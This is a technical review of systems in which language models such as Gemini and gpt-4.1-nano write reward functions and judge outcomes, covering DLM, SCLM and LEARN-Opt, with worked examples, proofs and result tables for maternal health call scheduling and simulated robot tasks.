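Behari and colleagues also compared the features in Gemini's rewards with those in the hidden rewards. Precision is the fraction of Gemini's features that belong to the hidden reward, and recall is the fraction of the hidden reward's features that Gemini included. Reflection improved recall significantly on 13 of the 16 commands. For the oldest mothers, for example, recall rose from 0.72 to 0.84. Precision hardly changed, averaging 0.61 over all commands before reflection and 0.62 after.

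Precision after reflection ranged from 0.06 to 0.96, although the paper calls both precision and recall consistently high. For the command about mothers without their own phone, precision was only 0.11 and recall 0.17, yet DLM scored 0.97. The hidden reward for this command uses two features, whether the husband owns the phone and whether the family owns it. A reward for mothers who are not listed as the phone's owner would pick out the same people without using either feature. Gemini may have written rewards like that, in which case precision and recall count correct answers as mistakes.

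The "technically challenged" command is harder to interpret. The model has to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" and slightly favour the mothers who face them. The hidden reward again favours mothers who use a husband's or family member's phone, but the command has many other reasonable readings. One of Gemini's first attempts favoured mothers who were illiterate, used their husband's phone or preferred evening calls. Reflection barely improved the choice of features, raising precision only from 0.04 to 0.06.

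In one example, neither candidate reward was close to the hidden one. The first required mothers to be aged 31 to 50 and, in most cases, to use someone else's phone. The second mainly favoured mothers aged 30 or under and Gujarati speakers, with a smaller bonus for a family phone. Gemini picked the second. Behari and colleagues treat this as a failure of reflection in which a person may need to intervene.

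The outcome reports make Gemini's choice look less unreasonable. It picked the second candidate, which gave the hidden group, mothers using a husband's or family member's phone, a slightly higher share of the engaged states (66.24%, against 65.31% under the first). But the two rewards, though very different, produced almost the same outcomes. No figure differed by much more than one percentage point between the two tables, so Gemini had little basis for choosing. Both rewards also came from misreadings, so neither choice could have corrected the problem.

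Even so, the score on this command rose significantly, from 0.79 to 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have found other features that correlate with the right ones. The precision figure may also understate the quality of the rewards. One reward after reflection favoured mothers who used their husband's phone and belonged to any of three organisations. Every mother in the printed tables belongs to one of the three, so the second condition changes nothing. The reward correctly favours half of the hidden group, but its precision is only one in four.

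### What the shares hide

All 16 commands begin with "While still prioritizing all". The outcome report has no information about this part of the command because the shares in each category add up to 100% regardless of how many mothers are engaged.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. Suppose the command is to favour the oldest mothers, and two policies have these results:

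| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| All engaged states | 1,000 | 600 |
| Engaged states among the oldest | 100 | 90 |
| Share of the oldest | 10% | 15% |
| Hidden reward | 300 | 240 |

The hidden reward is 0.1 × 1,000 + 2 × 100 = 300 for A and 0.1 × 600 + 2 × 90 = 240 for B. A is better for the oldest mothers and for everyone else. The oldest mothers' share of the total is 10% under A and 15% under B, but it is higher under B only because the other mothers lost proportionally more than the oldest did. A judge who sees only these shares would naturally choose B.

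With T engaged states in total and a share p for the target group, the hidden reward is

0.1T + 2pT = T(0.1 + 2p).

If two policies have the same total, the one with the higher share is always better. If the totals differ, a higher share can make up for a limited drop in the total. In the example, B's share would justify choosing it if B had more than 750 engaged states, since 750 × 0.4 = 300. The judge can't check this because the report leaves out T.

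Xiong and Tambe found a similar pattern when they ran DLM with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 800 simulated mothers. The favoured group's share of calls rose and fell over five rounds, and it peaked when the total reward collapsed. The match with the example is not exact, because the example uses shares of engaged states rather than calls.

VORTEX, their own system, keeps the original reward and has the language model add small bonuses to it. Its feedback includes both the total and the favoured group's share. In one example, the total falls from 82.4 to 80.7 while the share rises from 22.0% to 27.5%. DLM could also report totals without a fitness function for the command, because its simulator already counts the engaged states. A judge could then tell that A is better than B for both groups. When there is a real trade-off, as in the VORTEX example, someone would still have to decide how much of the total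 to give up. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists such trade-offs among the topics that need systematic study.

The report also covers only one feature at a time, which is a problem for commands about combinations. One command is to favour middle-aged mothers who speak Marathi. In the printed example, middle-aged mothers had 83.95% of the engaged states under the first candidate, and Marathi speakers had 83.14%. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, mothers in both could have had anywhere from 67.09% to 83.14%. For the second candidate, the range is 64.87% to 81.74%. Gemini chose the first, a sensible guess, but the ranges overlap too much for the tables to show which candidate gave these mothers the larger share. Six of the 16 hidden rewards target a combination like this. A separate line in the report for the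 combined group would solve the problem.

Commands that favour two separate groups are also difficult, because helping one group may harm the other. Verma and colleagues criticise DLM's choices in these cases as unpredictable and sometimes clearly suboptimal.

### A proof about searching for weights

Behari and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that a language model can find good weights through reflection. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features,

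R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

and assume that the model has already identified the features that matter. For the oldest mothers these are φ₁ = s and φ₂ = s × (oldest), and the hidden weights are w* = (0.1, 2). The search considers only weights on a grid of powers,

αᵏ for k = −K, …, K,

where α is often 10. The model gives a value V to the outcome report that a set of weights produces. The key assumption is *monotonicity*: if every weight in v is at least as close to its hidden value as the corresponding weight in u, then V(v) ≥ V(u).

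Proposition 1 states that, under this assumption, there is a transformer (the type of neural network behind Gemini) that finds the best weights on the grid. The number of valuations it needs grows only in proportion to K times the number of relevant features. The transformer runs a line search. It starts with every weight at its lowest value, multiplies the first weight by α as long as V rises, and then moves to the next weight.

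With α = 10 and a grid from 0.01 to 100, the search for w* = (0.1, 2) starts at (0.01, 0.01). It raises the first weight to 0.1, which is an improvement, then tries 1, which is worse, and goes back to 0.1. It then raises the second weight to 0.1 and to 1, tries 10, and goes back to 1. The search ends at (0.1, 1), the closest point on the grid, after six valuations. Checking every combination would take 25.

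The argument depends on the model judging outcomes accurately, which is the main thing in doubt. A judge who looks at the oldest group's share might keep preferring larger weights for that group well past 2. The word "slightly" in the command could also lead a judge to stop far short of the hidden reward's ratio, which values an engaged mother in the oldest group 21 times as much as most others. In one of the paper's examples, the reward before reflection was 0.6s + 0.4s × (oldest), a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. After reflection it was s + 0.2s × (oldest), or 1.2 to 1, which is even further from 21 to 1.

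There is also a mathematical problem, because rescaling a reward doesn't change which policy is best. The weights (0.1, 2) and (10, 200) therefore have the same optimal policy. If training finds that policy, the two outcome reports are identical, so V must be the same for both. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a 2022 paper, studies more generally which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies the same.

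The weights (2, 0.1) hardly favour the oldest mothers. Each is 1.9 away from its hidden value, while those in (10, 200) are 9.9 and 198 away. By monotonicity, (2, 0.1) must be worth at least as much as (10, 200), and therefore at least as much as the hidden weights themselves. The same argument works for any other weights, because some multiple of w* is always further away. To satisfy the assumption, a judge that sees only outcomes must therefore give every reward the same value, which makes it useless for choosing between them.

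Fixing the scale, for example by keeping the first weight at 0.1 and varying only the second, removes this contradiction. The judge would then have to prefer outcomes more as the second weight gets closer to 2, which is at least possible. But the line search can still stop too early. Raising the second weight from 0.01 to 0.1 may not change a single call, and V would then stay the same. The search moves on whenever V does not rise, even if the next increase would have led to a better policy. The definition of monotonicity allows such ties, but the proof does not account for them.

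Even a corrected proof would establish only that a suitable transformer exists. Behari and colleagues show how to translate the search into a network's weights, but Gemini's weights come from training. Their experiments don't show Gemini carrying out such a search either. The short example above needs six valuations, each with its own training run, but DLM trained only four policies per search. The printed rewards also have weights such as 3.5, 14 and 17, which are not on a grid of powers of ten, and Gemini often changed the features and the weights at the same time.

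## The Social Choice Language Model: goals with several parts

A command such as "favour older mothers and those on low income" contains two requests that can conflict. Calling an older mother on a good income means not calling a younger, poorer one. In the Decision-Language Model of Behari and colleagues, Gemini makes this trade-off implicitly when it chooses a reward. Verma and colleagues built the Social Choice Language Model (SCLM) to move this decision outside the language model. SCLM scores each candidate reward separately on each part of the command, then combines the scores with a rule that the user chooses.

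### What goes wrong with a single verdict

Verma and colleagues call each request a *clause* and treat it as a separate objective. A candidate reward is *dominated* if another candidate is at least as good for both favoured groups and better for one of them. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the *Pareto front*. Choosing between two rewards on the front means trading one group's gain against the other's. A dominated reward is worse for at least one group than some other candidate, and better for neither. When DLM chose rewards on the front, they came from very different parts of it, and some clearly favoured one group. In many other cases DLM chose a dominated reward, which could harm one of the groups the command was meant to help.

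A reward can also affect mothers whom the command doesn't mention. When the command was to prioritise low-income mothers, DLM's reward raised engagement among them but lowered it among highly educated mothers, which a health worker might neither want nor notice. A reward can also lower total engagement across the programme if the mothers it favours respond little to the extra calls.

### Scores for each clause and a rule to combine them

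SCLM first generates candidates much as DLM does, with four rewards in each of five rounds. It keeps all 20 in a pool, including those that Gemini did not select. A separate component, the *adjudicator*, then chooses from the whole pool, so it can still pick a good reward from the first round.

The adjudicator gives each reward R a score sᵢ(R) for each clause i. A *social welfare function* combines each reward's scores into one number. The idea comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine voters' conflicting preferences. Here the clauses correspond to voters and the rewards to candidates.

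The welfare functions all belong to one family, the generalised p-mean. For l clauses it is

f_p(R) = ((s₁(R)^p + … + s_l(R)^p) / l)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

The lower p is, the more the result depends on the worst-served clause. Verma and colleagues use three versions:

- The utilitarian rule (p = 1) takes the average, so it picks the reward with the highest sum of scores.
- The Nash rule (p = 0) takes the geometric mean, (s₁ × … × s_l)^(1/l), so it picks the highest product.
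- The egalitarian rule (p = −∞) takes the lowest score, so it picks the reward whose worst-served clause does best.

In the following invented example, each score is a percentage gain over the programme's usual policy:

| Reward | Older mothers | Low income | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 45 | 200 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 14 | 44 | 420 | 14 |
| C | 22 | 18 | 40 | 396 | 18 |

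The utilitarian rule picks A, the Nash rule picks B, and the egalitarian rule picks C. All three rewards are on the Pareto front, so more accurate scores would not settle the choice. With A instead of C, older mothers gain 18 points and mothers on low income lose 13, and someone has to decide whether that is worth it. The user can also give the clauses different weights. Doubling the weight of the low-income clause would put A last under the utilitarian rule.

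"Utilitarian" is a slightly misleading name because the rule adds up the percentage gain for each clause, so a 10% gain for a group of 50 mothers counts as much as a 10% gain for a group of 500.

### Two ways to compute the scores

The *simulator scorer* first runs a separate DLM search for each clause, as if that clause were the whole command. This produces a reward Rᵢ that serves as a yardstick for the clause. The score of a candidate R is then

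sᵢ(R) = (Vᵢ(R) − Vᵢ(default)) / Vᵢ(default),

where Vᵢ(R) is the total of Rᵢ that R's policy earns in simulation, and the default policy maximises engagement without favouring anyone. If the default policy earns 200 and the candidate's policy earns 230, the score is 0.15.

These scores can mislead if a yardstick doesn't match its goal. In one of the paper's examples, the command is to focus on young mothers, and Gemini answers with a reward for feature 7. But in the list Gemini received, feature 7 means that a mother completed 6th to 9th grade. This was a single draft, and the search would normally have others to choose from. If a reward like this became the yardstick, though, SCLM would measure the benefit to the wrong mothers.

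In the *LLM scorer*, Gemini reads one clause, a candidate reward's code and its table of outcomes, then rates how well the reward fits the clause from 1 to 5, with no reference for comparison. This is quicker but coarse. With two clauses, the 20 candidates can have only nine possible sums, so some must tie. Asking about one clause at a time is a sensible precaution. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its language model judges assess one criterion at a time in its main tests, to avoid halo effects, in which a judge's impression of one quality affects its ratings of others.

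Users can add clauses against side effects. For a clause such as "do not change the distribution for education", SCLM computes the earth mover's distance between the outcomes of the candidate and default policies. The distance measures how much engagement would have to move between categories, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For a clause about total benefit, SCLM counts all the engaged states.

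SCLM rescales the side-effect scores to run from 0 to 1 across the pool, but the paper describes no such step for the other clauses. This can give the clauses unintended weights. For example, if the scores for low income run from 0.05 to 0.25, a side-effect clause has five times the range and can easily dominate the sum.

### A guarantee for noisy scores

Both scorers make errors, and Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much these errors can cost. They assume that for some α between 0 and 1, every estimated score s̃ᵢ(R) satisfies

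α sᵢ(R) ≤ s̃ᵢ(R) ≤ sᵢ(R)/α,

where sᵢ(R) is the true score. Let B be the reward in the pool with the highest true welfare, and let P be the one that SCLM picks from the estimates. A p-mean never falls when scores rise, and multiplying all the scores by a number multiplies the p-mean by the same number. The estimated welfare f̃ of every reward is therefore also within a factor α of its true welfare f, which gives

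f(P) ≥ α f̃(P) ≥ α f̃(B) ≥ α² f(B).

The middle step holds because P has the highest estimated welfare. Picking P therefore loses at most a fraction 1 − α² of the best reward's welfare, which is 19% if α is 0.9 and 75% if α is 0.5.

The proof requires all scores to be positive, but the simulator's scores can be negative. A reward that leaves a group 10% worse off than the default policy has a true score of −0.10. With α = 0.9, the estimate would have to be at least −0.09 and at most −0.11, which is impossible. The rescaled side-effect scores also violate this requirement, because the worst candidate in the pool scores 0.

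Using the ratio Vᵢ(R)/Vᵢ(default) as the score would solve the problem for priority clauses, provided the yardstick rewards are positive. But the guarantee would then be weak. Suppose the best reward has a welfare of 1.2, a 20% improvement on the default. With α = 0.9, SCLM could pick a reward with a welfare of 0.81 × 1.2 = 0.97, which is worse than the default. The guarantee also covers only the choice within the pool, so it doesn't help if all 20 candidates are poor.

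### Results for commands with two clauses

Verma and colleagues tested SCLM on 12 commands, each favouring two groups defined by age, income or education. The simulations covered 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. One set used ARMMAN's records for the mothers' features and their behaviour without calls, while the other was entirely synthetic. Both sets used artificial effects for the calls, because the real data contained too few calls to estimate their real effects well.

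The evaluation took "low" and "high" to mean the most extreme bracket, such as the lowest income band, and measured the percentage change in that group's engagement compared with the default policy. The table gives the sum of the changes for the two favoured groups and the smaller of the two, averaged over 180 runs:

| Method | ARMMAN data: sum | ARMMAN data: smaller | Synthetic: sum | Synthetic: smaller |
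|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's first attempt | −0.9 | −7.3 | −0.3 | −15.2 |
| DLM | 6.2 | −5.3 | 3.9 | −7.8 |
| DLM with added advice on judging | 4.3 | −5.0 | 7.6 | −9.3 |
| SCLM, simulator, utilitarian | 21.5 | 2.2 | 28.9 | −2.3 |
| SCLM, simulator, Nash | 20.6 | 2.1 | 28.3 | −4.1 |
| SCLM, simulator, egalitarian | 11.5 | 2.1 | 16.4 | −1.2 |
| SCLM, LLM scorer, utilitarian | 8.7 | −6.5 | 14.3 | −4.0 |
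| SCLM, LLM scorer, Nash | −0.7 | −9.9 | 9.5 | −6.0 |
| SCLM, LLM scorer, egalitarian | 8.2 | −1.6 | 11.4 | −4.9 |

With the simulator scorer, SCLM clearly beat direct selection by Gemini under all three rules. Some of the lead may come from choosing among more candidates, because SCLM picks from all 20 while DLM returns the winner of its last round. Asking Gemini to make a final choice from all 20 would have tested this.

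The LLM scorer did much worse. On the ARMMAN data, its Nash version scored below DLM on both measures, although Verma and colleagues write that the LLM scorer beat all three baselines. Its utilitarian version had a slightly higher sum than DLM but a worse result for the less fortunate group. On the synthetic data, the LLM scorer beat DLM under every rule. So splitting the command into clauses may help by itself, but most of SCLM's advantage came from measuring each clause in simulation.

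The egalitarian rule is meant to protect the worse-served group, but on the ARMMAN data with the simulator scorer, the utilitarian rule did just as well for that group and achieved almost twice the sum. The egalitarian rule did better when the evaluation counted the two or three most extreme brackets as "low" or "high". But with three brackets, every method had a negative sum, so the gains in the most extreme bracket came partly from taking benefits away from mothers in similar circumstances.

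### Results for side effects

Another experiment used these 12 commands and six single-clause commands, adding clauses against unintended shifts. On the ARMMAN data, SCLM with the simulator scorer and the utilitarian rule reduced the average shift from 0.316 to 0.099, while the summed gain for the favoured groups rose from 13.1% to 15.4%. When DLM's prompt included the same request, the shift fell only from 0.302 to 0.276, and the 6.8% gain disappeared.

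The rise in SCLM's gain is odd. If the scores were exact and both versions chose from the same pool, the version that considered only the favoured groups would have found the largest gain. The increase could be due to chance, or the scoring measures may not quite match the evaluation.

For total benefit, SCLM's extra clause reduced the loss of engagement from 5.4% to 3.9%, but the gain for the favoured groups fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. DLM's loss fell only from 6.2% to 5.7%. In this experiment, Gemini's tables gave amounts instead of shares, and the prompt explained that the categories add up to the total, so the totals missing from the original DLM reports cannot be the only reason for DLM's poor choices.

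### Numbers for each clause instead of one fitness function

SCLM brings numerical scores back into the search. Nobody has to write a fitness function for the whole command, but the simulator scorer builds a small one for each clause, and the welfare function combines their scores into a single number. The main benefit is that people can inspect the parts. A health worker who dislikes reward A in the example above can see that it scored only 5 for low income and that the utilitarian rule chose it anyway. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models as judges, similarly argues that explicit priorities make a judge easier to audit and adapt.

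Language models also seem unreliable at making such trade-offs implicitly. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to recipients of unequal ability. Most models put productivity first, and all of them spread the tasks less equally than random assignment did. Threats or temptations in the prompt could make the allocations fairer. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred equal outcomes when choosing the fairest allocation from a menu, but rarely produced equal outcomes when asked to write an allocation. A model's trade-off can therefore depend on how it is prompted, whereas a welfare function applies the same rule every time.

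But the user still has to choose the rule. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that a small change in p can lead to a very different policy. They suggest offering decision-makers a few policies, at least one of which is close to optimal for any given p. In their tests on ARMMAN's programme, a single policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best available welfare for every p, and two policies achieved 98.2%. The choice of p may therefore have little effect on the welfare score, even when it matters a lot to particular groups. *PRIORITY2REWARD*, by Verma et al., more directly shows health workers how a generated reward changes the outcomes for each group.

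Xiong and Tambe object that SCLM, like DLM, may sacrifice the programme's original goal to the new preference. Adding a clause for total engagement reduces this risk, but it did not eliminate the loss in the experiment. VORTEX keeps the original goal and doesn't ask users for weights. However, its convergence proof assumes that the language model's interpretation of the preference corresponds to some implicit weight, so the trade-off is again hidden in the model.

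Scoring each clause separately also assumes that the command can be split into separate clauses. "Older mothers and those on low income" could mean two groups or only the mothers who are both older and on low income. The test commands avoided this ambiguity by joining the groups with "and also". Words such as "slightly" also need a weight, and a fixed weight may not be enough. *JudgeProfile* notes that judges may weigh qualities differently from one case to the next.

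The simulator scorer also requires more computation. A command with two new clauses needs three searches and 60 trained or computed policies instead of 20, although later commands can reuse the yardsticks. This was practical here because SCLM computes its policies with the Whittle index. Generating all 360 candidates for the 18 commands took about three hours per simulated population. In robotics, where each candidate needs a full training run, the extra searches would add substantial computation.

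The more basic limitation is that a person or a program must still turn each clause into a number. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) describes a practical bottleneck in having to write a numerical reward for every kind of expert advice. A language model can write a reward for "low income" because income is a variable in the simulator. For a goal such as good sportsmanship, SCLM would have to rely on the LLM scorer, which gave the weaker results.

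## LEARN-Opt: a language model writes its own performance metrics

The Social Choice Language Model requires a number for each clause of a command. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system in which a language model writes the formula for such a number. The system starts from a text description of a robot and a goal such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible". The model then writes candidate rewards and the code that measures how well the trained policies perform, which is in effect its own fitness function.

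The idea has a precedent in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a system that generates training environments from text. For each new task, a language model writes code that checks for success, separate from the reward. For "run forward", the check might test whether the agent's position has passed a threshold. *OMNI-EPIC* uses code because the vision-language models of the time were not accurate enough to judge success.

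### From a description to a ranking

A LEARN-Opt search has seven steps:

1. The language model reads the description and lists the name of every observation and action, such as the robot's forward speed.
2. It writes eight candidate rewards in Python. If one fails a basic test, such as running without errors, the model gets the error and repairs the code.
3. LEARN-Opt trains a policy on each candidate, runs it, and saves the raw data as a table with one named column per observation and action.
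4. The model reasons step by step about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric.
5. It writes one function that computes the metric from the table and another that ranks the candidates. The two functions together form an *analyser*. The model repeats steps 4 and 5 until there are three analysers.
6. Each analyser picks its top candidate, and the majority decides.
7. The model receives the winner's code and metric values and writes eight variations.

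The search runs for five iterations with the same three analysers. The main experiments use gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model. Three analysers can easily pick three different winners out of eight, and Cardenoso and Caarls do not explain how the system breaks that tie.

### A criterion fixed in code

The language model in LEARN-Opt chooses the metrics at the start, and the code it writes applies them in every round. This differs from the Decision-Language Model, where Gemini makes a new judgement each time it reads a pair of outcome tables.

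Scoring with code takes little compute. One Ant episode has 900 steps with 36 observations each, or 32,400 numbers, and a short function can average a column of them almost instantly. Without the code, a language model would have to read eight such tables in every round. The code also gives the same table the same score every time, and its scores are comparable across rounds, like those from a human-written fitness function. A person can read the few lines of code and correct them before the search continues.

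But the code ignores everything it does not measure. The Ant description gives forward speed in the robot's own coordinates, so an analyser that averages this column would give a high score to an ant that runs fast in a circle. The table also has a column for the angle to the target, and a metric that used it would detect the fault. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, give the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but instead pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs, earning a high reward for moving forward. A metric based on speed would miss this problem in every round, though anyone watching a video would notice it.

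The OMNI-EPIC paper argues that a success check is less vulnerable to reward hacking than a reward because the agent does not train on it. This protection is weaker in LEARN-Opt because, although the policies don't train on the metric, each round of selection favours rewards whose policies score well on it, including policies that exploit a gap in the metric. *SEES* (2026) finds the skills at which a household robot often fails and retrains the robot on them in simulation. A language model writes a yes-or-no success check for each skill, and the protection disappears because the robot earns its reward by passing that check.

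### Results on five robot tasks

Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five tasks in the IsaacLab simulator, running each system ten times per task. Eureka selected its rewards with a human-written metric. LEARN-Opt had no access to that metric during the search, but the researchers used it afterwards to grade both systems.

All training during a search used the same random seed, a number that fixes the chance events in a training run. The researchers then retrained a policy on each final reward with four new seeds. These are the results on the new seeds, where "default" is the handwritten reward that comes with the simulator:

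| Task and measure | Default | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, best run | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
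| Cabinet: share of steps with the door open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three tasks and lost on two. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. On the Ant, for example, the two systems differed by 0.25, while the standard deviation over the four seeds was about 0.4 for each. On average, though, both systems did worse than the default reward on every task.

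Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result. But they identified the best of the ten runs with the human-written metric, which a user of LEARN-Opt is not supposed to need. Without it, the user would have ten rewards and no clear way to tell which one reached 8.07. The analysers could perhaps vote on the ten winners, but each run generates its own analysers, and Cardenoso and Caarls did not test such a vote. For someone who runs the search once, the average is a better guide than the best result.

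The tasks also make the metric unusually easy to write. The cabinet description defines success as a door position above 0.35, and the human metric counts the steps at or above that position. The Cartpole description defines "upright" as an angle of zero. For the Ant and the humanoid, forward speed is already a named column. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether a model can turn a stated criterion into code, and much less whether it can decide what to measure when no criterion is given.

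### Why Eureka failed on the cabinet

LEARN-Opt beat Eureka most clearly on the cabinet task, where policies trained with Eureka's rewards almost never opened the cabinet. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute this failure to Eureka's inputs, a short goal and source code, which did not explain the task well enough. LEARN-Opt received a description of what the arm must do (move to the drawer, grasp it and pull) and of when the drawer counts as open.

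The two systems therefore differed in what the language model knew about the task and in who wrote the metric. Eureka failed even though it had the human metric, so its failure is not evidence that model-written metrics are better. The original Eureka, which used GPT-4 to write the rewards, had done very well on a cabinet task in an older simulator.

The human metric may have made matters worse. It counts steps with the door at 0.35 or beyond, but the simulator resets the scene when the door passes 0.39. A policy that pulls the door wide open may therefore score lower than one that stops just after 0.35. LEARN-Opt's description includes both numbers, so its model could write rewards that account for them.

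### What a human metric adds

A fairer test changes only the metric. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt again with the human-written metric in place of the three analysers and left the rest of the system alone. The table shows the results on new seeds, with the standard deviation over the ten runs in brackets:

| Task | Average, model's metrics | Average, human metric | Best, model's metrics | Best, human metric |
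|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (lower is better) | 5.59 (1.2) | 6.88 (3.4) | 3.40 | 3.38 |
| Quadcopter (lower is better) | 0.75 (0.49) | 0.46 (0.09) | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Ant | 5.30 (2.50) | 7.01 (0.41) | 8.07 | 7.49 |
| Humanoid | 4.46 (0.52) | 4.53 (0.33) | 5.42 | 5.14 |
| Cabinet | 0.15 (0.18) | 0.16 (0.22) | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On the Ant, the human metric raised the average from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the spread to about a sixth. The quadcopter shows the same pattern. With only ten runs each, the rise in the Ant's average is about twice its standard error, so chance could account for part of it, but chance is much less likely to explain the drop in spread. It is plausible that the model's metrics work well in most runs and badly in a few, and that the human metric prevents the bad runs. This is hard to confirm because the paper does not report which metrics the analysers used in each run.

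The other three tasks do not show a clear benefit. The averages for the humanoid and the cabinet barely changed, and the Cartpole average got worse. The Cartpole difference is small in practice, since the two averages correspond to typical pole angles of roughly 4.3 and 4.8 degrees.

With the human metric, the Ant's best result fell from 8.07 to 7.49. The best of ten runs tends to be higher when the runs vary more, which helps explain the drop. In both versions, the best run was a little over one standard deviation above the average. On the seed used during the search, the human metric improved both the Ant's average (from 6.27 to 8.12) and its best result (from 8.33 to 8.77). Someone who only wants one good policy can use that seed and benefit from the human metric.

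*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) includes a similar comparison with a different kind of judge. Its two search methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, differ only in the signal that ranks the candidates. ERA-S uses the reward or success test that comes with each benchmark, and ERA-U uses a vision-language model's rating of video frames. Over 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second among eight methods. This also suggests that a human-written signal helps, even when the alternative is good.

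### How often the analysers agree with the human metric

Cardenoso and Caarls also tested the analysers' choices directly. They took 150 random sets of trained candidates, had the analysers pick a winner from each set, and counted how often the same candidate ranked first on the human metric. They did this for the Ant, the humanoid and the cabinet, and averaged the results.

Accuracy rose with the number of analysers up to three, but adding more brought no significant gain. Accuracy fell when each analyser used more metrics. An analyser with several metrics must combine them into one ranking, so a less relevant metric can change which candidate ranks first. The main experiments therefore use three analysers with one metric each.

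This test is useful but strict, because picking a candidate almost as good as the winner counts as an error, just as picking the worst one does. It also reintroduces the human metric, since the researchers used the test to justify LEARN-Opt's settings on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

Because the results are averages over three tasks, they also don't show whether the analysers make occasional random mistakes or consistently misunderstand a particular task. Voting removes random mistakes much more easily than consistent ones.

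### Three votes from one model

Suppose that each analyser picks the right candidate with probability p and that their errors are independent. At least two of the three are right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.70, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so voting raises the accuracy by more than eight percentage points. With eight candidates, the accuracy could be slightly higher, because two wrong analysers may pick different candidates, and a tie-break could then favour the correct candidate.

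If the analysers always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help, and accuracy stays at 70%. Voting also helps little if the analysers tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose each analyser is right 95% of the time on the half of the task descriptions that are clear, but only 45% of the time on the half that are misleading, so its average accuracy is still 70%. Voting raises the 95% to about 99% but lowers the 45% to about 43%, so overall accuracy is only 71%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this effect on hard science questions. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

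*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes is

(p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The N voters are therefore worth about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With the same correlation, LEARN-Opt's three analysers would be worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that to 2.6. This could explain why Cardenoso and Caarls saw little benefit beyond three.

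The real correlation in LEARN-Opt may well be higher, because the same model writes all three analysers from the same description. It writes them at a temperature of 0.2, which makes its outputs vary little, whereas it writes the rewards at a temperature of 1. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and using one model three times is a more extreme case. Step-by-step reasoning may not help. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found that two wrong answers were more likely to match when it was on.

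Voting can do worse than a single answer. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of Gemini scored 77.38, compared with 78.54 for one ordinary call. The runs often misread a scene in the same way, such as by counting one person twice across two shots, so voting kept the error.

A stronger model may be more useful than extra votes from a weak one. Cardenoso and Caarls tried several models, and the only version to beat the default reward on the humanoid used gpt-4.1-nano to write the rewards and the larger gpt-4.1-mini to write the analysers. But this was the best result on one task, and using gpt-4.1-mini for both jobs did not beat the default.

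### Reward Copilot: human metrics without a combined score

Tandon, Mishra and colleagues, in *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, divide the work differently. A person chooses the metrics, sets limits for them and ranks them by importance, but doesn't have to combine them into one formula. For balancing a pole on a cart, the specification has three metrics:

| Importance | Metric | Acceptable range |
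|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time the pole stays up, as a share of the maximum | 0.85 to 1 |
| 2 | Total change in the pole's angle, divided by the maximum episode length | 0 to 0.03 |
| 3 | Total movement of the cart, divided by the maximum episode length | 0 to 0.05 |

A language model writes ten candidate rewards in each round. A policy trained on a candidate scores 1 when it stays within the limits and 0 when it doesn't, and the system drops any candidate whose average score is below 0.70. It compares the remaining candidates in pairs, starting with the most important metric. A candidate wins if it is better by a set margin. If neither is, the system moves to the next metric. The language model then revises the candidate with the most wins, using a report on its reward components.

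This procedure can produce a cycle. Suppose that the margin is 10% and that A, B and C score 100, 106 and 112 on the main metric, while A is far better than B on the next metric, and B far better than C. C beats A on the main metric. The other two pairs are within the margin, so the next metric decides them, and A beats B and B beats C. Each candidate has one win, so the ranking does not determine which one to choose.

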